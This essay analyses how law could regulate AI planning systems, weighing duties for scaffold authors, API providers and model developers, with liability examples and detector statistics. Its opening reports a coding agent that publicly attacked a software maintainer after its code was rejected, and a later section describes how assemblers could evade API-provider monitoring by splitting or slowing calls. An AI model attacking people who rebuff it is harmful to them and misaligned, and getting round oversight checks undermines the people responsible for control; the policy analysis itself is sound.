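Even a user who deliberately starts an autonomous system may not know what it will do. Yiheng Yao describes a report from February 2026 about a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to fix bugs, respond to other programmers and write blog posts, and did not review the attack before the agent posted it.

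The fairest rule would apply to people who knowingly built or ran a system that searches for and selects courses of action, whether or not they foresaw the particular plan. If the law required proof that users knew what the plan contained, they would benefit from not looking. The rule would still require some knowledge, so that it didn't punish people who had never heard of planning systems.

The rule must also be proportionate. A script that buys materials for a hobby poses almost none of the danger that worries Cohen, and a capability threshold would exclude it if it used a modest model. But if it used one of the strongest models, personal use would not make it safer. A planning restriction should therefore not copy the AI Act's exemption for personal use in full. It could start with a warning and reserve penalties for people who ignored the warning or caused serious harm.

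Enforcement is the weakest part of any rule for private users. A person who weighs the costs of breaking a rule might multiply the chance of being caught by the size of the fine:

expected cost = probability of detection × fine

Suppose a million people run forbidden scripts and the regulator finds 1,000 of them each year. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of being caught that year, so a fine of €1,000 has an expected cost of €1. Raising that to €100 would take a fine of €100,000, which would be far too harsh for most private scripts. The regulator could search more private computers instead, but that would be a serious intrusion for a small gain in safety.

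### Authors of free scaffolds

Many private users will download a script instead of writing their own. Someone who publishes a script is an assembler when they run it with a model at home. Whether they are also responsible for the planners other people build with it should depend on how much design work those people still have to do.

A general search library leaves nearly all of the work of assembling a planner to whoever uses it. The same code may find routes on a map or moves in a chess game, so its author is best described as a tool supplier. A paper that explains how to build a search loop supplies no working component, so its author is neither an assembler nor a tool supplier.

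A complete package, by contrast, may contain the prompts that propose and score actions, the code that selects among them and the settings for a particular model, so that the user only has to enter a password for an API. The user starts the planner but designs no part of it. For practical purposes, the package's author has assembled the planner, and a restriction should treat the author as its assembler. If hundreds of volunteers contributed to the package, the duty should fall on the maintainers who release it, since a contributor who corrected one function may never have seen the rest.

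Existing US liability rules would rarely cover such an author. The component-parts doctrine applies to commercial suppliers. Yao discusses an older rule, section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a person can be liable for giving "substantial assistance or encouragement" to someone else's breach of duty. That part of the rule requires the helper to know that the conduct is a breach, and an author who posts code for strangers seldom knows what they will do with it. The author would be more likely to be liable if they helped a particular user adapt the package for a clearly unlawful purpose.

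### Possession, use and publication

A legislator could forbid people to possess a planner, forbid them to use one, or place a duty on those who publish scaffolds.

| Rule | What it could prevent | What a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on possession | Planning before it starts | Evidence that somebody holds a complete planner, often on a private computer |
| Ban on use | The dangerous activity itself | Records or other evidence that the planner ran |
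| Duty on publishers | Easy access to ready-made planners | The published package and the identity of its maintainers |

The EU regulation on chemicals that people can turn into explosives is a precedent for banning possession. It generally forbids members of the public from possessing or using the most tightly controlled chemicals without a licence. Williams and colleagues note that sellers must also check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases.

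Chemicals are much easier to identify than planners. Anyone with a downloaded language model and a programming textbook already has most of what they need to build a planner, and banning that combination would be absurd. A narrower ban on complete planners would be easy to avoid, because a user could keep the loop and the model separate until just before running them.

A ban on use is better aimed because it would not affect people who download a package out of curiosity or researchers who study the code without running it. But running a script on a private computer may leave no evidence that anyone else can see, so the ban would often have an effect only after something had gone wrong.

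Publishers are fewer and easier to find than users. A rule for planners could follow the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans supplying tools designed primarily to break the digital locks on copyrighted works but doesn't generally ban possessing them. Such a rule would cover a package designed to turn a highly capable model into a planner, but not a general search library.

The rule would raise free speech questions because US courts have treated source code as protected expression, though that protection is not absolute. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that decrypted DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

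A duty on publishers would not remove copies that people had already downloaded or stop a competent programmer from writing a new loop, so it should require modest precautions that still help ordinary users. A package could come with a short search, a low spending limit and a requirement for human approval before each action outside the system. Users could remove these settings, but only deliberately, which would make it easier to prove that they knew what they were running.

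## The case for making the API provider answer

The publisher of a free scaffold cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, but many copies work only with a model on somebody else's servers. The API provider that runs those servers receives every request to the model and can refuse any of them. The model's developer does most of its testing before release, when some scaffolds do not exist yet, but an API provider would encounter a new scaffold on the first day a customer used it.

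The API provider also has an account and usually billing details for each customer, so it can ask what the requests are for. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can act without searching anyone's computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the right in its *Usage Policy*, for example, to warn users and to throttle, suspend or end their access. Fines deter few private users if a regulator finds only one in a thousand, and an API provider could find more.

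### No separate role in the AI Act

The AI Act sets no duties specific to API providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or a finished application. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, also lists copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A supplier that does this has the same basic duties as an API provider, even though the API provider sees every request and the supplier may see none.

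The duties Article 55 places on providers of systemic-risk models come closest to a duty to monitor. Monitoring API traffic is an obvious way to find serious incidents, but the FAQ does not list it as a requirement.

A planning restriction that used the Act's definition of "provider" would probably not cover a cloud company that hosts another developer's model, because the company did not develop the model and is often not the first to make it available in the EU.

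### When a cloud company hosts the model

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Abuse detection*, AWS may run classifiers on how customers use other developers' models as well as its own, and may share the resulting metrics with those developers. The process is fully automated, so nobody at AWS reads the requests. For most OpenAI models, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for further automated checks.

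Some developers receive more customer data. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a critical article about the June 2026 launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quotes AWS's warning that customers' data would leave AWS's security boundary. AWS allowed only one setting for these two models, which shares data with the provider.

The company that can examine the traffic therefore varies from model to model, even on the same cloud service. A planning restriction should place the duty on the company that runs the servers, because it can always stop answering requests. The developer may know more about the model, but it sees only the traffic that the host shares.

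### What 260 calls look like from the server

Suppose the company in Case 1 sends all 260 calls to one API provider.

| Information | Can the API provider see it? | In the steel-buying example |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Yes, if it scans or keeps the text | 130 proposed actions and 130 scores |
| Timing and volume | Yes | One burst of 20 calls, then four bursts of 60 |
| Tool definitions, which describe functions the model may call | Only if the customer sends them | Perhaps none, because the scaffold places the order itself |
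| Account | Yes | The company, but not the factories it serves unless it passes on identifiers |
| Code on the customer's machine | No | The lines that sort the scores and keep the best three |
| Use of other models and programs | No | Any cost forecast from elsewhere |
| Actions taken with the answers | No, unless a later request mentions them | Whether the company ordered any steel |

The API provider can learn little from the timing of the calls, since a shop that has the model translate 60 product descriptions also sends a burst of 60 calls. But the provider can see from the text that, of the first ten candidates, only the three with the highest scores reappear, each in ten new requests for a next action. It can infer from this that something is selecting among the candidates, even though it can't see the code that does so.

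A researcher who runs Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 would produce the same pattern of API calls without affecting anything outside the experiment. A marketing team would also produce it by having a model write ten slogans, rate them and develop the best three. The API provider would have to examine the content to distinguish these customers from the steel buyer, and it still might not know whether anyone acted on the results.

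The API provider sees more if the assembler uses its hosted features. OpenAI tells developers that it stores the data behind some agent and conversation features until the customer deletes that data. It also offers workspaces that run code on its servers. If the assembler put the search loop in one of these workspaces, the selection code would be there too. If the assembler instead asked for the whole search in a single request, one answer could contain the complete comparison.

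### A detector that is usually wrong

A detector can catch nearly all planners and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose an API provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 run planners that the restriction forbids. Its detector catches 95% of those planners and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. These rates are invented, and nobody appears to have published real ones for a planning detector.

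- correct flags: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- false flags: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Ordinary accounts outnumber forbidden planners by 999 to one, so even with a 1% error rate, ten out of every eleven customers the API provider flagged would have done nothing wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the provider would need to reduce that error rate to about 0.1%.

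The provider could also have people check the flags. At fifteen minutes each, 10,940 flags would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of work for one person. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the real planners and wrongly confirmed 5% of the rest, they would confirm 855 planners and about 500 innocent customers. That would raise the share of confirmed flags that are correct to 63%. A large API provider could easily afford this but would still miss 145 planners.

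The result also depends on how many planners the restriction covers. If it covered every search loop, it might apply to 100,000 of the million accounts. The same detector would then flag 95,000 accounts correctly and 9,000 falsely, so 91% of its flags would be correct. But the restriction would forbid something a tenth of customers do, mostly for harmless purposes such as buying steel. A restriction limited to the most dangerous planners makes more sense, but it is harder to enforce by watching traffic.

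### What companies forbid today

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 prohibits harmful uses such as fraud and weapons development. It also prohibits automating high-stakes actions in fields such as employment and credit without human review. It does not prohibit planning. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for the agents they build, including what those agents do through tools. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of forbidden uses, such as covert tracking and breaking into computer systems, but planning is not among them. The steel-buying product would most likely comply with both companies' policies.

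One of OpenAI's rules raises the same difficulty as a planning restriction. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to produce training material for competing models, including scores and rankings used as training feedback. A request for a score can look the same whether the customer uses the number to train a rival model or to choose a steel supplier. OpenAI therefore already has a rule that customers can break by how they use an answer after receiving it, although such a rule is much harder to enforce than to write.

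OpenAI once checked applications before launch. In October 2022, according to the policy's list of changes, it stopped making developers wait for approval. The next month it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Advance approval is therefore possible, but OpenAI gave it up when the company had far fewer customers than it has now.

### Customer checks and bans

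Both companies now verify the identity of some customers. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records, a description of the intended use, or a government identity document before it gives access to certain models or features. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who fails verification keeps any existing access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for a few uses. These checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but they reveal less about planning unless the company also asks what the customer is building.

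Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The increase could reflect a growing number of accounts as much as stricter detection. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the company's methods, which include classifiers and human review, but gives no total for bans.

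An API provider can cut off customers on a very large scale. The figures do not show that it could find planners, since the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions. The figures also do not show how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans, but some wrongly banned customers may never have appealed.

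Some violations are easier to detect because they involve known content. According to the same page, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in those six months, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known images. A planning loop has no fixed content to match, because its requests can be about any subject.

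OpenAI's treatment of dangerous requests shows what enforcement against planners might look like. *Safety checks* describes a system that classifies requests by risk and currently focuses on biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives an error and a warning by email, and loses access to the model if it continues, usually after seven days. OpenAI encourages customers to attach a code identifying the end user to each request, so that it can block one person without blocking the whole organisation. It does not require these codes, and it cannot currently unblock one.

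OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work. If a customer does not send user codes, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access. Under a similar rule for planning, a suspicious pattern from one factory could stop the steel-buying product for every other factory that uses it.

### What a ban in the contract should count for

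If API providers had to answer for planners, their easiest response would be to forbid planning in their terms of service. The rule against bare disclaimers in paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggests that such a ban should carry little weight.

*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, says the paragraph effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are intended for high-risk uses, and that this may set a high bar for their providers.

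By the same standard, a ban on planning should count for nothing if the API provider's website offers a tutorial on search loops. The ban should count for more if the technical documents repeat it, the tutorials comply with it and the sales staff turn away customers who ask for a planner.

However, paragraph 12 tests what a provider tells its customers, not whether it enforces its own rules. An API provider could delete the tutorial and keep serving every planner. A planning restriction should also require evidence of enforcement, such as records of customers the company questioned or cut off.

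Even an unenforced ban gives the API provider a contractual reason to end access. It also makes it hard for an assembler to claim it didn't know planning was forbidden. The ban is more useful as evidence against the assembler than as a defence for the API provider.

The guidelines are only a loose precedent. They are a draft, would not be binding even in final form, and classify finished systems, whereas an API may supply a bare model. But the AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse outside that purpose. A legislator could make the same distinction for planning and require precautions against foreseeable misuse even from an API provider whose ban is genuine.

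### What a duty to monitor could require

An API provider could reasonably be required to ask questions, check suspicious patterns and act on what it learns. Holding it liable for every planner it missed would be unfair, because it can't see enough to prevent them all.

Asking customers whether they are building a planner would probably achieve the most in Case 1. The purchasing company sells its product openly, so the API provider would learn more from the company's website than from 260 lines in a log. The provider could require large customers of its strongest models to state whether they are building a planner. OpenAI already asks some businesses about their intended use, and it approves access to its specialist cybersecurity models separately. In Case 2, the user might make only a few hundred calls a month, and if the provider asked every customer of that size, most of the forms would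 go unread.

Automated screening could cover smaller customers, but a flag should only start an inquiry. Cutting off every flagged account in the example above would harm 9,990 innocent customers to stop 950 planners. A person should review the evidence first, and the customer should have a chance to explain and to appeal. The API provider might limit the number of calls in the meantime if the suspected planner appeared especially dangerous. A permanent limit for everyone that was low enough to prevent 260 calls would also stop many ordinary applications.

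Once the API provider has confirmed that a customer is running a forbidden planner, it should have to end or restrict that customer's access. It would be in breach if it ignored a confirmed case or never checked for forbidden planners, but not if it checked carefully and missed one.

Screening intrudes on customers' privacy. The steel company's requests may reveal its stock levels, its suppliers and the highest price it would pay. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but it lets approved customers exclude their content. It would be hard for OpenAI to compare successive requests from those customers.

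As a compromise, the provider could store digital fingerprints of the model's answers for an hour and check new requests for the same passages. This could detect a fast search loop without keeping readable text, though an assembler could avoid detection by running the loop slowly or rewording the stored history. OpenAI already offers some customers automated safety monitoring that preserves their exemption from data retention, so the general approach seems feasible.

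Identity checks can also concentrate sensitive data with a few vendors, a risk the US Government Accountability Office has warned about, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Anthropic leaves identity documents with its contractor, Persona, instead of copying them to its own systems, but this still puts many people's documents in one place.

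The cost would also be harder on small hosting companies, which would need detection software and reviewers however few customers they had. Limiting the duty to models capable enough to fall under the restriction would reduce both problems. Companies that host only less capable models would not have to check for planning, and most private conversations would not go through the additional screening.

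### Ways around the API provider

Customers can divide a planner between API providers. If the steel company sent its 130 requests for proposals to one provider and its 130 requests for scores to another, each could easily mistake its half for ordinary work. The first would see some of its proposals reappear in later requests, but not their scores. The second would see the scores but might not know that a model had written the proposals.

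Dividing the calls may reduce performance only slightly, since Tree of Thoughts still worked well when a weaker model did the scoring. An assembler could therefore score the options with a small model run locally and use an API provider only to propose them.

Anthropic forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts or to open several accounts to avoid detection. It can look for this among its own accounts, but not among its competitors'. A company that passes requests on to several API providers may see both halves of an operation split between them. Vercel is one such company, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) explains how customers can attach user codes that providers including OpenAI and Anthropic can use to detect abuse. From 20 November, companies will need OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models. But an assembler who wants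 to stay unnoticed can bypass these companies by opening an account with each API provider.

The private user in Case 2 can avoid them all by downloading a model. Strict monitoring would give other assemblers a reason to do the same, and some planners would move to computers that nobody watches. Assemblers who left would have to accept a weaker planner if the models strong enough to fall under the restriction were available only through APIs. But if equally strong models could be downloaded, the duty would mainly catch people who had not tried to hide.

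## The case for sharing the duty

When a planner runs on a downloaded model, only the model's developer and the assembler can take precautions, and each can prevent things the other can't. A legislator could therefore give duties to both, and to anyone else able to reduce the danger.

One design gives each party a separate duty. The developer might have to test its model in standard scaffolds, and the assembler might have to limit what the finished product can spend. A party that performs its own task has complied, even if another party fails. Joint and several liability instead concerns compensation after harm. A victim may recover the whole loss from any liable party, and whoever pays can then claim the others' shares. A legislator could also let the parties decide by contract who takes which precautions and who pays if those precautions fail.

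### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same problem in AI agents, where responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties and none has a complete view of the risk.

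Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Act takes account of the problem by giving each role its own obligations. But the Act depends on a company being able to manage its product's risks using what its suppliers disclose, which may be too little or come too late. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the makers of an agent's tools perhaps the hardest case, because they are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. In Case 1, a supplier's cost-forecasting program might consistently underestimate the cost of risky purchases. The planner would then favour those purchases, although the supplier may never have heard of the planner.

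Joint and several liability spares victims much of the work of tracing causes. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he was not to blame. Similarly, someone harmed by a planner might not have to prove whether the model or the scaffold caused a bad decision.

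But both hunters had been careless. Joint and several liability determines how much a liable party may have to pay, but a court must first have a reason to hold that party liable. Unless the law imposed liability without fault, a developer that had met all its duties would not be liable just because its model was part of the planner.

### Four principles for dividing the work

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four principles for deciding who should have which duty. The table applies them to the steel-purchasing product.

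| Principle | Model developer | Purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the part that creates the risk | The model's training and built-in safeguards | The search loop, the tools and the spending limit |
| Ability to foresee the harm | General misuse and common scaffolds | What the product will buy, and for whom |
| Benefit from the product | Fees for model calls | The price customers pay |
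| Capability to reduce the risk | Research staff and computing power | Access to the finished product |

The principles can conflict, so Teichmann is too optimistic in arguing that duties divided in this way overburden nobody and leave no party free to blame the others. For example, someone who publishes a free planning package controls its design but earns nothing from it. The private user in Case 2 controls the script and benefits from it, but has little capability to test the model.

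For disputes between a developer and a company that retrains its model, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix it. Putting these questions first makes sense for preventing harm, since a party cannot take a precaution beyond its control or skill. Who benefits is more useful for deciding who should compensate victims, because a company that profits from a risky product can include the expected cost of compensation in its price.

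### What two precautions are worth

An example shows when sharing the duty makes sense. Suppose a factory builds a planner for its own use on a developer's model, so the factory is both assembler and deployer. The planner could cause an accident that costs other people €100 million. The probability is 20% if neither the factory nor the developer takes precautions, 12% if only one does and 2% if both do. Precautions cost each party €3 million.

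| Who takes precautions | Expected harm (€ million) | Cost of precautions | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One party | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Both parties | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The best result requires both parties to act. If the law made the developer bear all the harm, the factory would gain nothing from taking precautions, so it would not spend €3 million on them. The total would be €15 million instead of €8 million. The total would also be €15 million if the factory bore all the harm, because the developer would have no reason to act.

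Each party compares the cost of its precautions with its own share of the harm they prevent. If the other party already takes care, a party's precautions reduce the probability from 12% to 2% and the expected harm by 10. It will therefore take them only if

share of the harm × 10 > 3

which means that it must bear more than 30%. Any division that gives each party more than 30% is enough. With an equal split, each party spends 3 to save 5.

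A party that expects the other to be careless must bear a larger share of the harm before precautions are worthwhile, because its precautions then reduce the expected harm only from 20 to 12. The threshold rises to 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. With two parties, though, at least one bears half the harm or more, so it takes precautions whatever the other does, and the other then needs only a 30% share to take them too.

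The example favours sharing because the second set of precautions is worth even more than the first. A spending limit might work better, for instance, if the developer's tests had shown how the model tends to get around such limits. But if the developer's precautions alone reduced the probability to 4%, the factory would have to spend €3 million to prevent €2 million of expected harm, and a duty on the developer alone would be better.

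### When the deployer cannot pay

Now suppose the factory can pay only €10 million. Even if it owes half the harm, it can't lose more than that. Its precautions therefore save it at most 10% of €10 million, or €1 million, so it won't spend €3 million on them. Economists call a party in this position judgment-proof.

The table assumes that the law gives each party half the responsibility, and that the developer and the factory make no further agreement about precautions.

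| Rule | Who takes precautions | Total expected cost | What victims recover out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own half | Developer | 15 | 60 |
| Joint and several liability | Developer | 15 | 100 |
| A contract makes only the factory liable, even to victims | Nobody | 20 | 10 |

Joint and several liability solves the victims' problem, because the developer pays 90 and the factory 10. It doesn't by itself make the factory more careful, since the factory has only 10 to lose. But it gives the developer a strong reason to influence the factory, whose precautions would cut the developer's expected payment from 12% of 90 to 2% of 90, a saving of 9. The factory needs only 2 more to make its precautions worthwhile. The developer could contribute that amount or refuse to supply the model until the factory acted, and either way the total would fall to 8.

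Sharing the duty works only if the developer can check the factory at reasonable cost. Under joint and several liability, the developer would have reason to spend up to 7 on checks, compared with 3 if it owed only its own half. The arrangement is impossible if the factory has downloaded the model without telling anyone.

Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer covering the factory's half would expect to pay 6 if the factory were careless and 1 if it took precautions. A discount of 5 for taking precautions would persuade the factory to spend 3 on them, as long as the insurer could check that it had.

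The main objection to joint and several liability is that it can be harsh on whoever has money. The developer in the example pays €90 million although its share is only €50 million, and a party with a much smaller share could be in the same position. Many US states have limited or abolished the rule for this reason. A developer might also respond by refusing to serve small companies, including careful ones.

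The contract gives the worst result in the example only because it also binds the victims, who never agreed to it. The developer and the factory should be free to divide the cost between themselves. The law can allow this and still let victims claim in full from either.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has adopted this combination for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly covers software and AI, as Teichmann notes. It makes liable parties answer jointly and severally to the victim, though they can still divide the cost among themselves afterwards under national law. A contract cannot exclude or limit the victim's claim.

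Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault. A component can be intangible, so a language model can be one. The component's maker is also liable if a defect in the component made the finished product defective, as long as the product's manufacturer built the component in, connected it or agreed to its inclusion.

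Suppose the planner in Case 1 buys a weak grade of steel for a climbing frame, which collapses and injures a child. The factory that made the frame would be liable for a defective product. If a court found that the planner was defective too and had caused the accident, the purchasing company would also be liable. If the planner's defect came from a fault in the model, such as wildly inaccurate estimates of strength, the developer would be liable as well. The family could claim the full amount from any of the three.

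The developer would have a defence if its model's estimates were sound and the defect, such as a dangerous search loop, was in the design of the purchasing product. The maker of a sound part would usually escape liability, as under the component-parts doctrine in US law.

The Directive also requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products likely to be connected to it. If the purchasing company expected customers to connect its planner to an automatic ordering system, it could not defend the planner by showing that it was safe on its own.

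Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, for losses such as death, injury, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A factory whose planner overpaid for steel would have to rely on its contract or on other laws. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many developers of free scaffolds.

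### A breach without harm

Compensation requires a loss, but someone could break a planning restriction without hurting anyone. If a company secretly ran a forbidden planner for a month and then switched it off, there would be no victim to compensate. A regulator would have to determine which party had broken its own duty and fine that party.

Shared fines would be unfair. Suppose an assembler ignored a developer's published warning about search loops. If the regulator could collect the assembler's fine from the developer, the developer would pay despite having done everything the law required, and would have less reason to test next time. Separate duties are therefore better for the restriction itself, with joint and several liability for any harm that follows.

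The two can still support each other. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. If a planning restriction counted as such a requirement, proving a breach would make a victim's claim much easier. The proposed AI Liability Directive would also have helped victims prove what caused their loss. Teichmann treats it as pending, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

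Cohen's argument for a restriction concerns catastrophes, where compensation is a poor substitute for prevention. The factory in the example could not pay for an accident costing €100 million. Similarly, the largest AI company could not pay if a planner caused a loss of several trillion, so the threat of liability would not deter it in proportion to the harm.

### How a weak duty on one party can backfire

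If a legislator accepts separate duties but starts with a mild one for assemblers, products could become less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this could happen with a game-theoretic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Its players are a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose AI, and a "specialist" that adapts it to a particular use. In Case 1, the generalist would be the AI model's developer and the specialist the purchasing company.

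They act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much safety to build in, or abstains.
4. The specialist can add more safety, or abstain.
5. The companies divide the revenue, which depends on the final product. If either abstained, both get nothing.

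In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, a company that adds *x* earns *x*/2 from it and spends *x*². Its best choice without regulation is 0.25, so the two together reach 0.5. The table uses examples from the paper and adds two rows calculated from the paper's equations, one for a floor of 0.38 and one for a high floor on the specialist alone.

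| Minimum safety level | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

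If a safety floor of 0.49 applies only to the specialist, the generalist can stop working on safety, because it knows the specialist must meet the floor by itself or leave the market. The specialist complies but makes almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be with no rule. With a floor of 0.38, the product is nearly a quarter less safe than with no rule. If the floor is below 0.375, the generalist earns more by continuing its safety work, so the rule changes nothing.

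A strong duty on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the generalist takes all the profit. With suitable duties on both, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each company benefits from the other's safety work but can't rely on the other's promise to do it, and regulation makes that promise credible.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, under the simple version's cost and revenue rules, some weak safety floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies chose the product's performance as well as its safety. Some floors backfired there too, when they were just below the unregulated safety level and fell mainly on the specialist.

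The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for planners. One is that the specialist can always make up, at a cost, for safety work that the generalist leaves out. But an assembler that rents a model through an API cannot retrain it, so a developer that cut its safety work might lose the customer. The result also assumes that the regulator enforces its floors perfectly and that there is only one generalist, with no rival offering a safer model.

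In the simple version, the generalist works on safety only because customers pay more for safer products. Real customers may pay little to protect strangers from a planner. If developers currently did nothing about the risk, a weak duty on assemblers could not make them do less. The model is still a good reason not to regulate assemblers alone, but it doesn't show how much a weak duty would reduce developers' safety work in practice.

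### Cooperation and contracts

Separate duties work only if the parties exchange information. Two papers from the think tank CERRE discuss how parties could do this under the AI Act. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, accept that giving one party primary responsibility before a product's release can avoid duplicated work. After release, they recommend "accountability across the value chain", in which every party has to share what the others need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents. This division suits planners because an assembler may build a new scaffold long after the developer has finished its tests.

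Meyers and colleagues also point out that, under the current rules, developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor their models after release or to exchange reports of serious incidents with the companies that build on them. If such a model turned out to plan dangerously in one company's scaffold, other companies using the same model might not hear about it. Meyers and colleagues propose a shared system for reporting incidents across industries, with protection for trade secrets.

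Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that companies request information through their direct suppliers. Suppose the purchasing company's cost-forecasting supplier relies on a model from a third firm. The Act's requirement for written agreements in high-risk products suggests that the company should deal with each supplier directly, but it may not know that the third firm exists. Under Schnurr's proposal, the company would ask its direct supplier, which would then ask the third firm.

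A chain is more practical but can lose information. If each company passed on 90% of the relevant warnings, only about 73% would get through three links. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send some information without being asked, such as notice of an update that changes the risks, and answer specific requests for the rest. Suppliers could give highly sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer.

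Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk product, in order to spare firms that don't know where their services end up. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. Large technology suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. For a planning restriction, the limit would be hard to justify if it excused the developer of a powerful downloadable model merely because the assembler had never signed a contract.

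Schnurr also acknowledges that contracts have limits. One party may have much more power or information than the other, and voluntary cooperation may break down "precisely when it matters most", after a serious incident. Joint and several liability could make companies even less willing to cooperate, because anything one company revealed might help the others shift the cost onto it. The law should therefore require companies to share safety information after an incident, even if their contracts don't.

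Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the government agency IMDA in January 2026, asks organisations to limit their agents' permissions and to allocate responsibilities clearly, both internally and in contracts with outside parties. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents, including those that use someone else's. An update in May 2026 added advice and case studies on third-party agents and on systems of several agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

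A default like this gives victims and regulators somewhere to start. In Case 1, a factory that used the purchasing product could not just refer them to its suppliers. But the factory may not know that the product makes plans, and it may be unable to pay for the harm. It would also have to negotiate protection with much larger companies. The default would be fairer if those companies also had duties they could not remove by contract.

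### Would everyone leave it to someone else?

The best-known objection to shared duties is that when many parties share a duty, none of them performs it. The numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose four parties share the harm equally, and each can still take a precaution that costs 3 and reduces the expected harm by 10 if the others take care. Each party would spend 3 to save itself only 2.5, a quarter of the reduction. All four therefore have a reason to do nothing, although each precaution is worth more than three times its cost.

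The objection is convincing if the law only tells everyone to be careful and divides the cost of any harm among them afterwards. It is much weaker if each party has its own duty and its own penalty. Suppose a regulator caught one in five parties that skipped their precautions and fined each one it caught €20 million. The expected fine for skipping them would be €4 million, so any party whose precautions cost less than that would save money by taking them, however many other parties had duties.

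The regulator must be able to check whether each party met its duty without resolving a dispute about the others. It can read a developer's test results even if the assembler has disappeared. It doesn't need to know how the model was trained to find out whether an assembler set a spending limit. A general duty to "cooperate on safety" would not meet this requirement, because every party could say that it was waiting for someone else.

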